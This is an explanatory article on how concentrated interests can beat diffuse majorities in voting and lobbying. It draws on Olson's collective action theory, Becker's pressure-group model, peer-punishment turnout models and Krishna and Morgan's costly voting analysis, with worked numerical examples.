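# Special-interest domination in voting systems: when concentrated interests beat diffuse majorities

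## What does it mean for a concentrated interest to beat a majority?

In political economy, special-interest domination occurs when a small group gets the decision it wants from a democratic system even though everyone else combined loses more from it than the group gains. Economists and political scientists have used the idea to explain tariffs, farm subsidies, tax breaks and weak pollution rules. They disagree about how often it happens, partly because some count every minority victory as a case of it.

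*Special Interest Politics*, part of an OpenStax economics textbook, describes a clean-air rule that would cost ten large companies $8 million each and give the average person in the United States $10 worth of benefit. With about 340 million people in the country, the benefits come to $3.4 billion, more than forty times the $80 million cost. But hardly anyone will give up an afternoon for $10, while a company facing an $8 million loss has good reason to hire a lobbyist. If the ten companies stop the rule, the country as a whole is $3.32 billion worse off.

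A person's stake, written v, is what they gain if their preferred option wins rather than loses. Political scientists usually call this intensity. A concentrated interest is a group in which each member gains or loses much from a decision, like the ten companies. A diffuse majority is a larger group on the other side in which each member gains or loses little. Companies can't vote. Their owners and workers can, but they number far fewer than 170 million, so if the companies win, something other than a plain count of everyone's preferences has produced the result.

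### Two yardsticks

We need a standard for which side should win before we can say that the wrong side won, and two are in common use. The notation here comes from *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012). Voters choose between A and B. A share λ of them prefers A, with an average stake of v_A, and the remaining 1 − λ prefers B, with an average stake of v_B.

On a head count, A should win if λ > ½. Stakes play no part.

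On the total-stakes test, also known as the utilitarian test, A should win if

λ · v_A > (1 − λ) · v_B.

This test adds up the stakes on each side, weighting everyone's equally, and the larger sum wins. If A is the majority's option, the minority deserves to win on this test when v_B / v_A, the ratio of its per-head stake to the majority's, exceeds λ / (1 − λ). When the split is 51 to 49, that threshold is about 1.04, so a minority that cares 5% more per head deserves to win. When the split is 90 to 10, the threshold is 9.

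Take 1,000 voters, of whom 900 prefer A and have $10 each at stake. The other 100 prefer B.

| Stake of each B supporter | Total stakes, A against B | Winner | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $9,000 against $5,000 | A | The majority wins and should win on both yardsticks |
| $120 | $9,000 against $12,000 | B | The minority loses the head count but should win on total stakes |
| $50 | $9,000 against $5,000 | B | Domination: the minority wins against both yardsticks |

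Domination means that a concentrated interest wins even though it has fewer members and smaller total stakes than its opponents. The top and bottom rows have the same numbers of voters with the same stakes, and differ only in the result. So a minority's intensity alone can't show whether there is domination. A group can care five times as much per person as its opponents, as it does here, and still have no claim to win by either headcount or total stakes.

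The clean-air rule is a lopsided example of the same thing. Each company's stake is 800,000 times the average person's, but ten companies would each have to lose more than $340 million to outweigh the public's $3.4 billion. The totals are much closer in a second OpenStax example, in which a carbon tax in a town of 10,000 would benefit each resident by $300 and cost two factories $1 million each. The residents would gain $3 million in total, and the factories would lose $2 million. If the factories block the tax, this too is domination, but the totals would be equal if the residents' benefit were a third smaller than estimated.

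The opposite failure occurs when a majority wins a vote that, judged by total stakes, it should lose. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) gives the example of a public park that 10,000 people value at $100 each, while 11,000 people would each lose $2 from it. The park loses the vote, and the community forgoes a net gain of $978,000. This is one form of what writers since the eighteenth century have called the tyranny of the majority. Any remedy for it gives intense minorities more power, and some of that power may go to minorities like the one in the $50 example.

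### Why a minority victory is weak evidence

Suppose 100 dairy farmers get a price support that 900 milk drinkers would rather not pay for. An observer can see who won and count the two sides, but can't tell whether the case fits the second or third row of the table without estimating what each farmer and each milk drinker stood to gain or lose. The same goes for election studies in which a small group turns out heavily and wins. They show that intensity had an effect, which may be what a utilitarian would want.

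Estimating stakes is hard. Money is the usual unit, but $10 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one, and some stakes, such as a right to marry or freedom from a religious rule, have no obvious price. Surveys can instead ask people how strongly they agree with a policy, but Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, thought it highly doubtful that such polls measure intensity in a form that means much for a political system.

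Kendall and Carey also had a deeper objection, which was that intense preferences should not prevail just because they are intense. Their article opens with a case where letting them prevail seems natural. Two couples are deciding how to spend an evening, and three of the four people have mild preferences, while Mr. Smith is exhausted and cares enormously about staying in to talk. Anyone who shares Kendall and Carey's doubt can still use the total-stakes test as a measure without treating it as the last word on justice. For this subject it is more useful than a head count, which makes every minority victory wrong by definition and so leaves nothing to investigate.

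### From Madison to Olson

Assemblies took account of how strongly voters felt long before anyone expressed the idea as an inequality. Posner and Weyl report that citizens in Sparta voted by shouting, and men shut inside a nearby building judged which side was louder. A determined minority that wasn't too small could outshout a half-hearted majority.

The modern argument usually starts with James Madison's *The Federalist 10* (1787), which defended the proposed American constitution. Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest opposed to the rights of others or to the community's "permanent and aggregate interests". The criterion of community interests is close to the total-stakes test, but the criterion of rights is separate, because a policy can violate someone's rights even when its total gains exceed its total losses.

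Madison worried little about minority factions because he thought the majority could defeat them "by regular vote". A minority faction might "clog the administration" and convulse society, but it could not carry out its plans under constitutional forms. He was more concerned about majority factions, and his remedy was a large republic with many different interests. In such a republic, a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing the rest, and finds it harder to act together if it does.

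Madison's confidence that a majority can vote down a minority faction depends on conditions he did not spell out. The majority has to know that the faction is acting against it, turn out, and vote on that question rather than another. Madison seems to have lost some of this confidence. Dahl (2005) writes in *James Madison* that experience of the new system led him to believe that the greatest threat came from a minority, and that members of the majority needed a party to protect their rights against it.

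Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, had put the intensity problem at the centre of democratic theory half a century earlier, in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). He asked what to make of a bare majority that slightly prefers one option when a large minority very strongly prefers the other. In a passage that Kendall and Carey reproduce, Dahl doubted that anyone would advocate majority rule in every such case. They also cite a contemporary, Henry Mayo, who thought the case artificial and unlikely to arise, except perhaps with alienated or permanent minorities. Dahl looked for an institution that would deal with it. Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of student notes on the book, records that he considered judicial review and the equal representation of states in the Senate, found that neither solved the problem, and concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could.

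Dahl was mostly concerned with minorities that deserve to win but don't, while economists writing at about the same time were more interested in groups that win when they shouldn't. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, assumed that parties care only about winning office. If everyone were perfectly informed, he argued, such a party would give each citizen's preferences the same weight, because each has one vote and the party gains nothing by trading one person's vote for another's. But when information takes time and money to get, some people can sway votes besides their own and some can pay for the campaign, so a party that wants to win has to give their preferences extra weight.

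Downs also explained who these people would tend to be. Most people earn all their income from one or two sources but spend it on many things. A policy that affects a source of their income therefore matters a lot to them, while one that raises the price of a single product they buy hardly matters. For this reason, he expected democratic governments to favour producers over consumers, even though the consumers of nearly any product outnumber its producers, and he gave tariffs as the notorious example.

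A 1959 article by Gordon Tullock and *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which he wrote with James Buchanan, examined how people trade votes under majority rule and how these trades can produce wasteful spending. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) offered a reason why small groups organise more easily than large ones.

### The pivotal vote

Much of this theory rests on a fact about large elections: one vote almost never changes the result. A vote is pivotal when it makes or breaks a tie. Suppose a coin toss settles ties. An additional vote for A then matters in two cases. If the other votes are level, it turns a coin toss into a win. If A is one vote behind, it turns a loss into a coin toss. Either way A's chance of winning rises by half, so Krishna and Morgan write the probability that a vote for A is decisive as

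½ · Pr(tie) + ½ · Pr(A is one vote behind).

In a committee, the chance that one vote decides the outcome can be large. If twenty members each choose as if by tossing a coin, they split evenly about 18% of the time, and a twenty-first member then decides the outcome. In an electorate of a million, the votes for option A can total anything from zero to a million, and a single vote decides the outcome only when the total is at the exact middle.

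The probability that a vote is pivotal depends on what one assumes about the forecast. Suppose each of a million voters independently has a 51% chance of choosing A. The probability of an exact tie is then about 10⁻⁹⁰. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, Gelman (2024) complains about people who believe figures that small. The calculation treats the 51% as known exactly, but no forecaster knows it nearly that precisely.

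Gelman's post presents a lower bound, due to Toby Ord, that allows for the uncertainty. It assumes only that the forecast of the vote share has a single peak. Suppose the underdog has a probability p of winning, and the peak lies on the favourite's side. The underdog wins if its share is between 50% and 100%, which is half of the possible range, so the average density of the forecast over that half is 2p. The density falls away from the peak, so it must be at least 2p at the 50% mark. With n voters, one vote changes the share by 1/n, so the chance of a tie is at least about 2p/n. For two evenly matched candidates, that is 1 in n. For an underdog with a 10% chance and a million voters, it is 1 in 5 million. When one candidate is almost certain to win, p is close to zero and the bound is far lower. Gelman points out that the chance of a tied presidential vote in California is far below 1 in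 20 million.

One vote can decide an American presidential election only if the voter's state is tied and the winner needs that state. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, multiplied the probabilities of these two conditions a week before the 2008 election, using forecasts for each state. The average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the outcome. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

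A person with $8 million at stake in the 2008 result, and an average chance of deciding it, could expect to gain about 13 cents by voting. A person with $10 at stake could expect a minute fraction of a cent. The first has 800,000 times as much reason to vote as the second, but neither could expect to gain enough to cover the bus fare to the polls. So even people with very large stakes have too little selfish reason to vote in an election that size, and the companies in the clean-air example would be foolish to rely on their own ballots.

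The calculation changes for voters who care about other people. As Ord notes, the chance of being decisive shrinks roughly as 1/n while the total benefit to the population grows with n, so the two roughly cancel. Someone who counted the whole $3.4 billion as a gain would value a 1 in 60 million chance of securing it at about $57. Public-spirited voting could in principle restore the diffuse majority's influence, but only if those voters know about the rule and it decides the election.

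### Five routes to a minority victory

If everyone must vote on a single question and each person knows which option is better for them, the result depends only on λ, and the minority always loses, however intense its preferences are. A concentrated interest can win only if at least one of these conditions fails or it bypasses the ballot.

Full turnout is usually the first condition to fail. When voting is voluntary and takes some effort, people with more at stake may vote at higher rates, and Krishna and Morgan prove that under certain conditions this makes large elections follow the total-stakes test, which would rule domination out. A concentrated interest can also win because people with $10 at stake seldom find it worth the effort to learn how a decision affects them (rational ignorance). Elections for office bundle many questions together, so a candidate may side with single-issue voters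 and lose few votes among the many who mildly disagree. Organised pressure through lobbying, campaign money and help with persuading others can move politicians without changing the number of people on each side. Finally, people can trade or buy votes. In OpenStax's example of logrolling, the legislative version, 51% of legislators pass one bill with a bridge or hospital for each of their districts, although the other members might have opposed any one of the projects on its own.

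## Why would a small group organise better than a large one?

Lobbying takes money and effort, and everyone in a group benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped with it. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that sharing an interest does not mean people will act on it together, even when they are all rational, want the same thing and agree on how to get it. Many political scientists in the 1960s assumed that they would, much as one person would act alone.

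Suppose a policy is worth $80 million to the group that wants it, and a $2 million lobbying campaign would secure it. If ten companies share the gain equally, each gets $8 million. Any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still come out $6 million ahead.

If the group is 10 million people, each gains $8. Contributions of 20 cents each would pay for the campaign and leave everyone $7.80 better off. But a person who keeps the 20 cents still gets the $8 if the others pay, and if the others don't pay, 20 cents won't fund the campaign. Each of the 10 million people is therefore better off keeping the money, whatever the others do. Economists call it free riding when people leave others to pay for something they benefit from anyway.

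Real campaigns rarely have a fixed price, and more spending improves the odds without guaranteeing success. If another $1,000 raises the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth $80,000 to the group as a whole, $8,000 to one of ten companies, and less than one cent to one of 10 million people.

In a group of n equal members, each gets 1/n of whatever a contribution brings in. A selfish member therefore stops spending when

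(1/n) · (the group's gain from the last dollar) = $1,

which means that the last dollar still brings the group $n. The group as a whole would want to continue until the last dollar brought in only $1. Ten companies acting separately stop at $10, so they underspend too. Olson expected this, and wrote that voluntary action in small groups usually ends before it reaches the best level for the group. With 10 million members, nobody contributes unless a dollar brings the group at least $10 million.

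Unequal shares help a small group act. If one company stands to get half of the $80 million and nine others split the rest equally, the big company keeps paying until its last dollar brings the group $2, of which it gets $1. Another dollar would then return only 11 cents to each smaller company, so they pay nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

This argument assumes that group members are selfish. Olson granted that altruists might act for a large group, but thought this rarely mattered where economic interests were at stake, and he considered his theory less useful for religious and philanthropic organisations. The theory therefore leaves out public-spirited voters, who might restore the diffuse majority's influence.

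### How large groups organise anyway

Trade unions, farmers' associations and doctors' associations lobby despite their large memberships. Olson argued that people join them under compulsion or for a separate benefit that only members receive, which he called a selective incentive. This benefit can be quite trivial; Philanthropy Daily gives the example of a calendar of nature photographs.

Suppose an association for the 10 million people charges $10 for a membership that includes insurance, which is worth $12 to each member and costs $6 per member to supply. If one person in twenty joins for the insurance, the association has 500,000 members and a surplus of $2 million, enough for the campaign. Olson concluded that the political power of large organisations is a by-product of the other things they do for their members.

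Competition can undo this arrangement. A firm that does no lobbying could sell the same insurance for $7 and take the members away, so the association needs something rivals can't easily copy, like a respected professional journal or a legal right to require membership. Olson thought most unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership. People with no such association, like milk buyers, are among what he called the "forgotten groups".

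### When the larger group does better

The $80 million example divides a fixed prize among more and more people. A subsidy works roughly this way, but clean air doesn't, because one person breathing it leaves no less for anyone else. If each person gains $10 however many others there are, a larger group has a larger total stake, and its campaign may cost no more than a smaller group's.

Olson's critics start from this difference. Oliver and Marwell (1988) argue in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that the effect of size depends on how the cost of the shared benefit changes with the number of people who enjoy it. Larger groups act less often if the cost rises with their number, but they should act more often if it hardly changes, because they have more resources and are more likely to contain a few people who care a great deal and have the means to act. A court case against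 a polluter, for example, costs about the same whether a thousand people live downwind or a million, but the million are more likely to include someone with both the motive and the skill to bring it, such as a retired lawyer with asthma.

That argument relies on people being different. Nöldeke and Peña, in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, study a group of identical people who get a shared benefit only if enough of them contribute, and who lose their contributions if too few do. When success takes more than one contributor, even in the best equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, success becomes less likely and members' expected payoffs fall as the group grows. So a large group's best chance of success may come from its unusual members, and we can't tell much from the average stake of $10 about whether it has any.

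In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, Esteban and Ray (2001) reach a more general result by modelling groups that compete for a prize. The prize can be partly private, like money, and partly public, like clean air, and the cost of effort can rise at different rates. If cost rises with the square of effort or faster, larger groups do better however private the prize is. If it rises more slowly, larger groups still do better when the prize is public enough, and the public share required falls to zero as the cost approaches the square of effort.

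A simplified case shows where the square comes from. Let effort a cost a member a^α, divide a wholly private prize equally among n members, and suppose that a unit of effort improves the odds equally whichever group supplies it. Each member's effort is then proportional to n^(−1/(α−1)), and the group's total effort to

n · n^(−1/(α−1)) = n^((α−2)/(α−1)).

When α is 1.5, a group 100 times as large makes only a hundredth of the total effort. When α is 2, the two groups make the same total effort. When α is 3, the larger group makes ten times as much. Each member still does less in the larger group, but a little effort is very easy when the burden of effort rises steeply, so the larger group's total can be higher.

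The realistic value of α depends on the kind of effort. Giving a second dollar is about as hard for a donor as giving the first, so α for money is close to 1 and Olson's argument is at its strongest. Time is different, because the fifth evening in a week is much harder to give up than the first. But the result for steeply rising burdens also requires the first bit of effort to be almost no burden. If it takes an hour to find out that the clean-air rule exists and whom to write to, a person with $10 at stake may never begin.

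### Why the losers might push back

Olson's theory concerns one group at a time. Gary Becker, an economist at the University of Chicago, modelled two opposing groups in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983). One group gets a subsidy, the other pays for it, and both spend resources on political pressure.

The people who pay for a transfer usually lose more than the recipients gain. A milk price support, for instance, makes some people stop buying milk they would have enjoyed, and that loss benefits no farmer. Economists call this extra loss deadweight cost. If consumers lose $1.10 for every $1 farmers gain, they have slightly more reason to resist the policy than farmers have to push for it, and if they lose $3, they have three times as much reason. Becker argued that the losers therefore resist a transfer more strongly the more wasteful it is, and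 that this keeps very wasteful transfers small and favours less wasteful ways of paying the same group.

Larger losses create more political pressure only to the extent that the losers can organise. If 10 million consumers free ride almost completely, tripling their losses may still produce hardly any pressure. In the clean-air example, the companies might win even though the public would lose about $42 for every $1 the companies saved.

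Becker's model also gives small groups an advantage that has nothing to do with free riding. The waste from taxing one person grows roughly with the square of the tax. If a subsidy of R comes from n taxpayers in equal amounts, the total waste is proportional to

n · (R/n)² = R²/n.

Spreading the cost over ten times as many people cuts the waste by nine tenths and removes some of the resistance. Becker therefore expected successful groups to be small compared with the groups that bear the cost.

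### Asking for less

A small group can also reduce resistance by demanding less. *Size, fungibility, and the strength of lobbying organizations* (Levine and Modica, 2017) models two groups that lobby a politician over a transfer from one to the other. The group that sets the agenda chooses the size of the proposed transfer. Each group needs resources to pay the politician and to get its own members to contribute.

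In their working paper, Levine and Modica (2016) assume that each group has a fixed cost per member of acting together. If that cost is $3, a majority of one million has to spend $3 million before it can offer the politician anything, while a group of 1,000 has to spend only $3,000. If the small group asks for $3 million, the majority would spend as much on organising as it stands to lose, so it has no reason to fight. Each member of the small group gets $3,000 and each member of the majority loses $3. If the small group asked for $5 million, the majority would stand to lose $2 million more than it would spend on organising, so it would have a reason to fight. The small group therefore does best by asking for exactly what it would cost the majority to organise, which Levine and Modica describe as being "not too greedy".

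In this model, the small group wins when the prize is fungible, meaning that the winners can use it to pay the politician, as they can with a cash subsidy. The large group wins when the prize is neither fungible nor used up by sharing, as with civil rights. Either group may win a prize that is not fungible but is used up by sharing. Levine and Modica offer this as an explanation of why small groups seem so effective at getting financial favours and so much less effective on questions of rights.

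The model also limits domination, since no single transfer can cost the majority more than organising would. But this limit applies to each transfer separately. A thousand groups could each take $3 from everyone, and the majority would gain by organising only if a single effort could deal with many of the transfers at once.

### Parties that make their members vote

A party faces the same free-rider problem in an election, because voting takes effort and all its supporters benefit from a victory whether or not they voted. Levine and Mattozzi (2020), in *Voter Turnout with Peer Punishment*, start from evidence that people vote partly because others will know if they don't. Before the 2016 Republican caucuses in Iowa, Ted Cruz's campaign mailed likely supporters their own voting records and their neighbours'. Disapproval from friends and colleagues can also push people to vote.

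In their model, a large party and a small party compete for a prize worth V in total to the winner, such as control of taxes, subsidies or government jobs. Each party sets a norm that members should vote unless it would cost them more than a certain amount. Everyone can see who voted, but it's harder to tell whether someone who stayed at home had a good excuse. A person who broke the norm fails to give a convincing excuse with probability π₀, and a person with a genuine excuse fails with probability π₁, which is no higher. The ratio θ = π₁/π₀ measures how hard monitoring is, from zero, where nobody with a genuine excuse is punished, to one, where members can't use excuses to tell who broke the norm.

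Let φ be the share of members who vote and c(φ) the cost of voting for the last person whom the norm obliges to vote. The expected punishment for that person has to be at least c(φ), or they would stay at home. Members with genuine excuses then face an expected punishment of θ · c(φ) each, and they make up a share 1 − φ of the party. The cost of reaching turnout φ, per member, is therefore

C(φ) = (voting costs of those who turn out) + θ(1 − φ)c(φ).

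Suppose 600 of 1,000 voters belong to a large party and 400 to a small one, with voting costs spread evenly from $0 to $100 in each. If each party wants 300 votes, the large party needs only half its members and can excuse anyone whose cost exceeds $50. Its voters' costs average $25 and total $7,500. The small party needs three quarters of its members, including people with costs of up to $75, so its total is $11,250. With perfect monitoring there are no other costs, and the large party has the advantage.

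Now suppose that people who break the norm always get caught, but four in five members with a genuine excuse fail to convince anyone. The large party needs a punishment as bad as losing $50. It has 300 excused members at home and wrongly punishes 240 of them, at a cost of $12,000. The small party needs a harsher punishment, as bad as losing $75, but it has only 100 excused members at home and wrongly punishes 80 of them, at a cost of $6,000. The small party can now get its 300 votes for less.

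| Difficulty of monitoring (θ) | Large party's cost for 300 votes | Small party's cost for 300 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7,500 | $11,250 |
| 0.5 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 0.8 | $19,500 | $17,250 |
| 1 | $22,500 | $18,750 |

With evenly spread costs, the threshold is θ = ½. These totals leave out any harm that punishment does to bystanders. An earlier version of the model, in *Voter Participation with Collusive Parties* (2016), includes this harm, because ostracising someone also deprives their friends of company.

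Levine and Mattozzi treat the election as an auction in which both sides pay their bids, win or lose. The party willing to turn out more voters before the cost reaches the value of the prize has the advantage. When θ is 0.8, the small party can turn out all 400 of its members for $20,000, because it has no non-voters to punish. The large party would have to spend $24,000 to turn out as many. So the small party has the advantage if the prize is worth less than $24,000. Above that, the large party is willing to turn out more than 400 voters, and the advantage switches abruptly to it.

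An advantage doesn't guarantee victory. If one party were sure to win, the other would give up. The favoured party would then relax, and its opponent could surprise it. In equilibrium both parties vary their efforts unpredictably, and Levine and Mattozzi suggest that this is why real campaigns keep their turnout plans secret.

Because the prize is worth the same total to both parties, the total-stakes test gives a tie, and a small-party victory is not domination. But the small party can keep its advantage when it has slightly less at stake in total, and its victory would then be domination. If, in the same example, the large party has $22,000 at stake and the small party has $20,500, the small party would still turn out all 400 members if it had to, while the large party would turn out at most about 353.

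A very small group can't have this advantage, because some people vote without any pressure, out of civic duty or enjoyment, and a large party has more of them. If a tenth of a party of 900,000 always votes, an opposing group of 50,000 will lose even if every member turns out. Levine and Mattozzi prove that the small party has the advantage when monitoring is hard enough, the parties are close enough in size and the prize is of intermediate value. If the prize is low, people who would vote anyway decide the result, and if it is high, the large party is willing to turn out more of its members. If winning is worth the same amount to each person in either party, as it might be in a dispute over rights, the larger party has more at stake in total and keeps the advantage however hard monitoring is.

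The evidence that monitoring raises turnout is stronger than the evidence about who gains from it. Levine and Mattozzi cite a study of Mexico in which parties bought less turnout where they found it harder to monitor their local organisers. They also cite Patricia Funk's work on Switzerland, where they say postal voting reduced turnout by making it harder to see who had voted. Both fit the model, but neither shows a small party winning because monitoring became harder. The model also assumes that punishing people is no burden to the punishers. Levine and Mattozzi leave open why anyone would shun a neighbour for not voting if doing so were a burden.

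### Duties and chores

Ten companies are far too few to win an ordinary election, however well they organise. Yet such groups often seem to do well at lobbying, and a theory of organisation should explain the difference. In *Social Mechanisms and Political Economy*, Levine, Mattozzi and Modica (2025) distinguish duties such as voting, which people partly like doing, from chores such as lobbying, which they don't.

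When some people feel a duty to take part, the larger group starts ahead without any organising effort because it has more willing participants. A small group has to make up that difference before it can benefit from its other advantages.

When lobbying is a chore, even the most willing member gives something up to do it. Suppose that member gives up $10 worth of time, and that θ is 0.8 as before. To get anyone to act, the group needs an expected punishment of at least $10 for those who refuse, which means that members with genuine excuses face an expected punishment of $8. In a group of one million, almost all of whom are excused, these members' expected punishments total nearly $8 million before the lobbying has achieved anything. In a group of 1,000, the total is less than $8,000. This is much like the fixed cost per member in Levine and Modica's model, and it explains why having more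 members can make a group weaker.

A large group could avoid much of this cost by appointing a hundred activists instead of involving every member. But somebody would have to pay the activists, and each member would still have a reason to leave that to the others, which is the free-rider problem Olson described.

The distinction predicts that the 100 dairy farmers from the earlier example would lose a well-attended referendum on milk prices but do much better in meetings with the legislators who set those prices. Records of trade protection and public policy can show whether small producers actually win such favours.

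Turnout in school board elections is low, and few people seem to feel a duty to vote in them. Levine and Mattozzi cite research by the political scientist Terry Moe showing that teachers' unions consistently defeat parents in these elections, although there are more parents. They suggest that parents are hard to monitor because they are scattered through the population, while the teachers belong to one organisation. They accept that other explanations are possible. For example, each teacher may simply have more at stake than each parent. The costly voting model, in which people vote only if the expected benefit exceeds the personal cost, could then predict the same result without any monitoring or punishment.

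## Can an intense minority win a large election by turning out more?

If a teacher has more at stake in a school board election than a parent, the teacher has more reason to vote. The costly voting model shows how far higher turnout can make up for smaller numbers. Gersbach, Schichl and Tejada (2025), in *No Midcost Democracy*, trace voting costs in voting theory back to at least Riker and Ordeshook (1968). In Krishna and Morgan's version, the side with the larger total stakes wins a large election, even if it is the minority. This result, which would rule out domination through turnout alone, depends on there being enough people for whom voting is almost no trouble. Where such people are scarce, a minority can win with much less at stake in total than its opponents.

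### What makes a person vote

Voting takes time and trouble, and c is what a person would pay to avoid it. On average, voting gains them their stake times their chance of being pivotal, so they vote if

v · Pr(Piv) > c.

If one vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the election, a person with $120 at stake votes when they value the time and effort of voting at less than 12 cents, while a person with $10 at stake votes only when they value it at less than one cent.

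In Krishna and Morgan's model, people know their own side, stake and cost of voting. They know how these vary across the electorate, but not what they are for any other individual. The cost of voting can be as low as zero and is unrelated to a person's side or stake. Nobody gains by voting for the option they like less, so people choose only whether to vote. The model leaves out people who vote whatever the cost.

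The chance of being pivotal depends on how many others vote. If very few people are expected to vote, one vote may well decide the result, so more people find voting worth the trouble. High expected turnout lowers that chance and keeps people at home. In equilibrium, turnout is at a level where everyone's estimate of the chance is correct.

Compulsory voting reduces the election to a head count, so the earlier minority of 100 people with $120 each at stake would lose. The same happens if voting is voluntary but takes no time, effort or money, because everybody votes anyway.

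When voting is a burden, people who hardly care about the result stay away. Chakravarty, Kaplan and Myles (2018) show in *When Costly Voting is Beneficial* that this can leave society better off even if the burden benefits no one. This happens only if enough voters have low stakes and the average stake is high enough.

### The underdog effect

Let q_A be the probability that a person picked at random from the electorate turns out and votes for A, and q_B the probability that they turn out and vote for B. A tie makes a vote for either side pivotal. Otherwise a vote for A matters only when A is one behind, and a vote for B only when A is one ahead, so

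Pr(Piv_A) − Pr(Piv_B) = ½ · [Pr(A one behind) − Pr(A one ahead)].

Compare a result of 10 votes for A and 11 for B with a result of 11 for A and 10 for B. Both involve 21 voters, and there are equally many ways for each to come about. The only difference is that one vote for B replaces one vote for A, so the first result is q_B/q_A times as likely as the second. The same holds for 11 and 12, 12 and 13, and every other such pair. Therefore

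Pr(A one behind) / Pr(A one ahead) = q_B / q_A.

If A expects fewer votes than B, A is more likely to be one vote behind than one vote ahead, so an extra vote for A is more likely to decide the result than an extra vote for B. This underdog effect gives supporters of the trailing side an additional reason to turn out, whatever their stakes.

In *A unified analysis of rational voting with private values and group-specific costs*, Taylor and Yildirim (2010) find that in small electorates, members of the minority vote at a strictly higher rate than members of the majority, but the majority is still more likely to win.

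### Why the larger total stake wins

Suppose that costs are evenly spread, so that the number of people with a cost below two cents is twice the number with a cost below one cent. The share of A's supporters who vote is then proportional to v_A · Pr(Piv_A), where v_A is their average stake. Multiplying by λ, the share of the electorate that prefers A, gives A's votes. The same steps for B lead to Krishna and Morgan's central equation:

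q_A / q_B = [λv_A / ((1 − λ)v_B)] × [Pr(Piv_A) / Pr(Piv_B)].

The first bracket compares the two sides' total stakes. The second is the underdog effect.

Suppose A has the larger total stakes but expects fewer votes. The left side of the equation is then less than 1. The first bracket is greater than 1 because A has more at stake, and the second is greater than 1 because A is the underdog. Two numbers greater than 1 can't multiply to something less than 1, so this is impossible. An expected tie is also impossible, since the second bracket would equal 1 and the first would not. The side with more at stake in total must therefore expect more votes.

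The underdog effect does shrink its lead. When both sides expect many votes, the second bracket is close to the square root of q_B/q_A, and solving the equation gives

q_A / q_B ≈ [λv_A / ((1 − λ)v_B)]^(2/3).

If everyone has the same stake and 60% of people prefer A, A gets about 57% of the votes.

The side expected to get more votes can still lose, especially in a small election, so Krishna and Morgan study what happens as the electorate grows. The share of people who vote falls towards zero, because otherwise one vote would almost never matter and nobody would have a reason to turn out. The number of voters still grows without limit. If it did not, one vote would keep a fair chance of mattering, and a larger electorate would supply more people willing to cast it. Krishna and Morgan show that the expected gap between the two sides eventually outgrows the random variation in their votes,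 so in large elections the side with the larger total stakes wins with probability approaching one.

With a large electorate, the argument also doesn't need to assume that voting costs are uniformly distributed. Each vote has only a tiny chance of changing the result, so only people with costs very close to zero vote. A smooth distribution is approximately uniform over that narrow range, so the argument only needs the density of costs to be positive at zero.

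Suppose 900,000 people have $10 each at stake, 100,000 have $120 each, and individual costs of voting are spread evenly from zero to $10. Solving the equations gives about 360 votes for the majority's option and 430 for the minority's, and the minority wins more than 99% of the time. If the minority's members have only $50 each at stake, the majority wins by about 155 votes to 105.

| Minority's stake per person | Total stakes, majority against minority | Expected votes, majority against minority |
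|---|---|---|
| $120 | $9 million against $12 million | about 360 against 430 |
| $50 | $9 million against $5 million | about 155 against 105 |

So fewer than 800 people in a million vote, even in the closer contest, where members of the majority vote only if their cost is below 0.4 cents and members of the minority only if theirs is below 4.3 cents. Such turnout is unrealistically low, and laboratory tests give a better idea of whether the mechanism works. Within the model, however, only people who hardly mind voting take part, so the result depends on how many of them each side has.

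### When cheap votes are scarce

Suppose that the share of people with a voting cost below c is proportional to c^k. Costs are evenly spread when k is 1, but low costs are much rarer when k is 2, because halving c then leaves a quarter as many people below it. Krishna and Morgan's theorem does not cover k = 2, where the density of people at zero cost is zero, but the same equations still give an answer.

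A person with stake v votes if their cost is below v · Pr(Piv), which now has a probability proportional to v^k · Pr(Piv)^k. The equation for votes becomes

q_A / q_B = [λ · average of v^k among A's supporters] / [(1 − λ) · average of v^k among B's supporters] × [Pr(Piv_A) / Pr(Piv_B)]^k.

The earlier argument by contradiction also applies here, so the side with the larger sum of v^k has more expected votes. This is the same as comparing total stakes only when k is 1. When k is 2, the sum uses squared stakes, so a person with five times as much at stake counts 25 times as much.

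In the table below, 90% of the electorate have a stake of 1 and 10% have a stake of 5, the same proportions as in the $10 and $50 example. The last column gives the majority's share of the votes in a large election.

| k | People with a cost under 1% of the maximum | Majority's weight | Minority's weight | Majority's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 | 75% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 60% |
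| 2 | 0.01% | 0.9 | 2.5 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.9 | 12.5 | 26% |

With k at 2, the minority wins comfortably, although it has fewer members and little more than half as much at stake in total. This is domination through turnout alone, with no lobbying, ignorance or punishment. The minority wins only when k is above about 1.37. As k falls towards zero, stakes matter less and less, and the election approaches a head count.

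A value of 2 could easily arise if voting requires two separate chores, such as registering and travelling to the polls. Suppose some people find each chore almost effortless, but those who find one easy are no more likely to find the other easy. A voter's total cost is close to zero only if both chores are easy, so the share of people with a total cost below a small c is proportional to c². A third unrelated chore makes it c³. Gersbach, Schichl and Tejada list understanding the question, registering, travelling and waiting in line among the costs of voting. Each additional burden would shift influence towards people with high stakes if the burdens were independent, but the shift would be smaller or absent if the same people found all of them easy.

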